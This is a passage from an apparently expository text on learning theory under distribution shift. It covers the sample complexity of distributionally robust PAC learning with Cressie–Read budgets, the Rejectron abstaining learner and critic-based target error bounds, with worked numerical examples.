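Another approach is to ask for a low risk on every target within a stated distance of the source. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, work out how many examples this takes. For an order $q > 1$ and a budget $B$, they allow every target that satisfies

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{D_s}[r^q] - 1}{q(q-1)} \le B,$$

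where $r$ is the density ratio. Larger orders penalise extreme ratios more heavily, and as $q$ approaches 1 the left side becomes the KL divergence of the target from the source.

For the 0–1 loss, the worst target in this set moves as much probability as it can onto the predictor's mistakes. Its risk depends only on the source risk $R_s$ and not on which inputs the predictor gets wrong. For $q = 2$, it is

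$$R_s + \sqrt{2B\,R_s(1-R_s)}$$

until this reaches 1. A predictor with the fewest training mistakes therefore also has the lowest estimated worst-case risk, so the robust objective gives no reason to prefer another predictor.

In the bass example, the shift has an order-2 budget of 0.889. For a predictor with a source risk of 2%, this gives an upper bound of 20.7% on the target risk, which is tighter than the 27.8% from the KL budget but looser than the 10% from the weight ratio. The table shows how small the source risk must be to guarantee a target risk of at most 5%, and how many examples the perceptron would need for that guarantee at 95% confidence if it keeps at most 100 of them.

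| What we know about the shift | Source risk needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 5% | 5,900 |
| Weight ratio of 0.2 | 1% | 28,500 |
| Order-2 budget of 0.889 | 0.13% | 212,000 |
| KL budget of 0.51 | 0.00007% | 411 million |

None of these numbers depends on the number of coordinates. But if we ask for a guarantee on every source distribution, the VC dimension $d$ returns. When some predictor in the class is perfect on the source, Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that the number of examples required is of order

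$$\max\Big\{\frac1\varepsilon,\ \frac{B^{1/(q-1)}}{\varepsilon^{q/(q-1)}}\Big\}\Big(d + \ln\frac1\delta\Big)$$

for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, with constants that depend on $q$. For $q = 2$ and a fixed budget, this grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$ instead of the usual $d/\varepsilon$. The lower bound applies to every class with at least three predictors, and it holds even if the learner may return a predictor from outside the class.

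If no predictor is perfect, the required number of examples for $q = 2$ grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms, as it does without a shift. Earlier work had an upper bound of order $d/\varepsilon^4$. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is worse for orders $q$ below 2. For the KL divergence, the right rate is still unknown, and Aigner-Horev and colleagues suspect it may not be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

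The lower bound does not contradict the perceptron's figures because it concerns the hardest source distribution, where the data need not have a large margin. Robustness to a budgeted shift increases the number of examples required by both kinds of bound, but it does not change whether that number depends on the dimension. As with a KL budget, no finite budget covers a target distribution with yellow pixels.

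### Letting the predictor abstain

A learner can handle arbitrary new inputs if it may decline to label some of them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives such a learner $n$ labelled source examples and $n$ unlabelled target examples. It assumes that the true rule belongs to a class of VC dimension $d$ and is the same on both distributions, but the distributions can be arbitrarily far apart.

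The Rejectron algorithm first trains a predictor $h$ in the ordinary way. It then searches the class for a second predictor that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target examples. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining target examples until there is no such predictor left.

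The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, so it is a possible rival. If $h$ is still wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the target sample after rejections, the search continues. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of that sample, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

Rejectron also never rejects a training example. The region it accepts depends on at most about $1/\varepsilon$ rivals, so its complexity is of order $d/\varepsilon$, and the usual argument for zero training error limits source rejections to order $d/(\varepsilon n)$, up to logarithms. This equals $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. More precisely, with

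$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

the learner mislabels at most a share $2\varepsilon^*$ of target inputs and rejects at most $\varepsilon^*$ of source inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d = 10$, a million examples of each kind and 95% confidence, these limits are 6.8% and 3.4%. With 10,000 of each, the limit on target errors is 57%.

In the red-pixel example, the rules $x$ and $x \oplus y$ are rivals whichever one the trainer picks. If the target sample contains enough photographs with a yellow pixel, Rejectron therefore rejects all such photographs, so it makes no mistakes on them but also gives no answers. In general, the target rejection rate can exceed the source rejection rate by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions. If no input is more than five times as likely in the target as in the source, the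 target rate is also at most five times the source rate, or 17% in the million-example case.

Rejectron needs the unlabelled target examples because an adversary could otherwise find one input that the predictor accepts and mislabels, then repeat it in every test. The target examples let Rejectron detect when many of them fall where rivals disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified variant, which ignores the training labels, on handwritten letters. The classifier was trained on lower-case letters, and the test set contained either repeated examples that it mislabelled or a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. The variant achieved high accuracy while rejecting mostly the adversarial examples or the capitals.

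Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on the sum of target errors and source rejections. For each VC dimension $d$, the bound holds for some class, even with unlimited unlabelled target data, so no algorithm can improve this rate for all classes by more than logarithmic factors. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), quotes the same rate. Without a shift, the error would fall as $d/n$, so protecting against arbitrary targets slows the rate, which still depends on the dimension. The guarantee also weakens if the labels are noisy. If the best rule errs on a share $\eta$ of both distributions, no learner can guarantee errors and rejections below order $\sqrt\eta$, which is 10% for $\eta = 1\%$, ignoring constants.

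Searching for rivals can also produce a bound for a single trained classifier that never abstains. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method by Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg that trains a *critic* to agree with the classifier on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The bound is the sum of the classifier's source error, the critic's disagreement rate on the target minus its rate on the source, and a sampling term. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 2.7 percentage points, regardless of the number of parameters or coordinates.

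Mishra and Liu do not train the critic to disagree with the classifier on target inputs that resemble source inputs. On their benchmarks, this gave tighter bounds than the earlier method while keeping them reliable. The bound assumes that, outside the region of overlap, the classifier disagrees with the critic at least as often as with the true labels, and that, within that region, it errs no more often on the target than on the source. Nobody can check either assumption without target labels. Even when both hold, the bound may be of little use. If the classifier has learned the correct rule $x$ and the critic finds $x \oplus y$, the error bound on photographs with yellow pixels is 100%, although the classifier labels all of them correctly.
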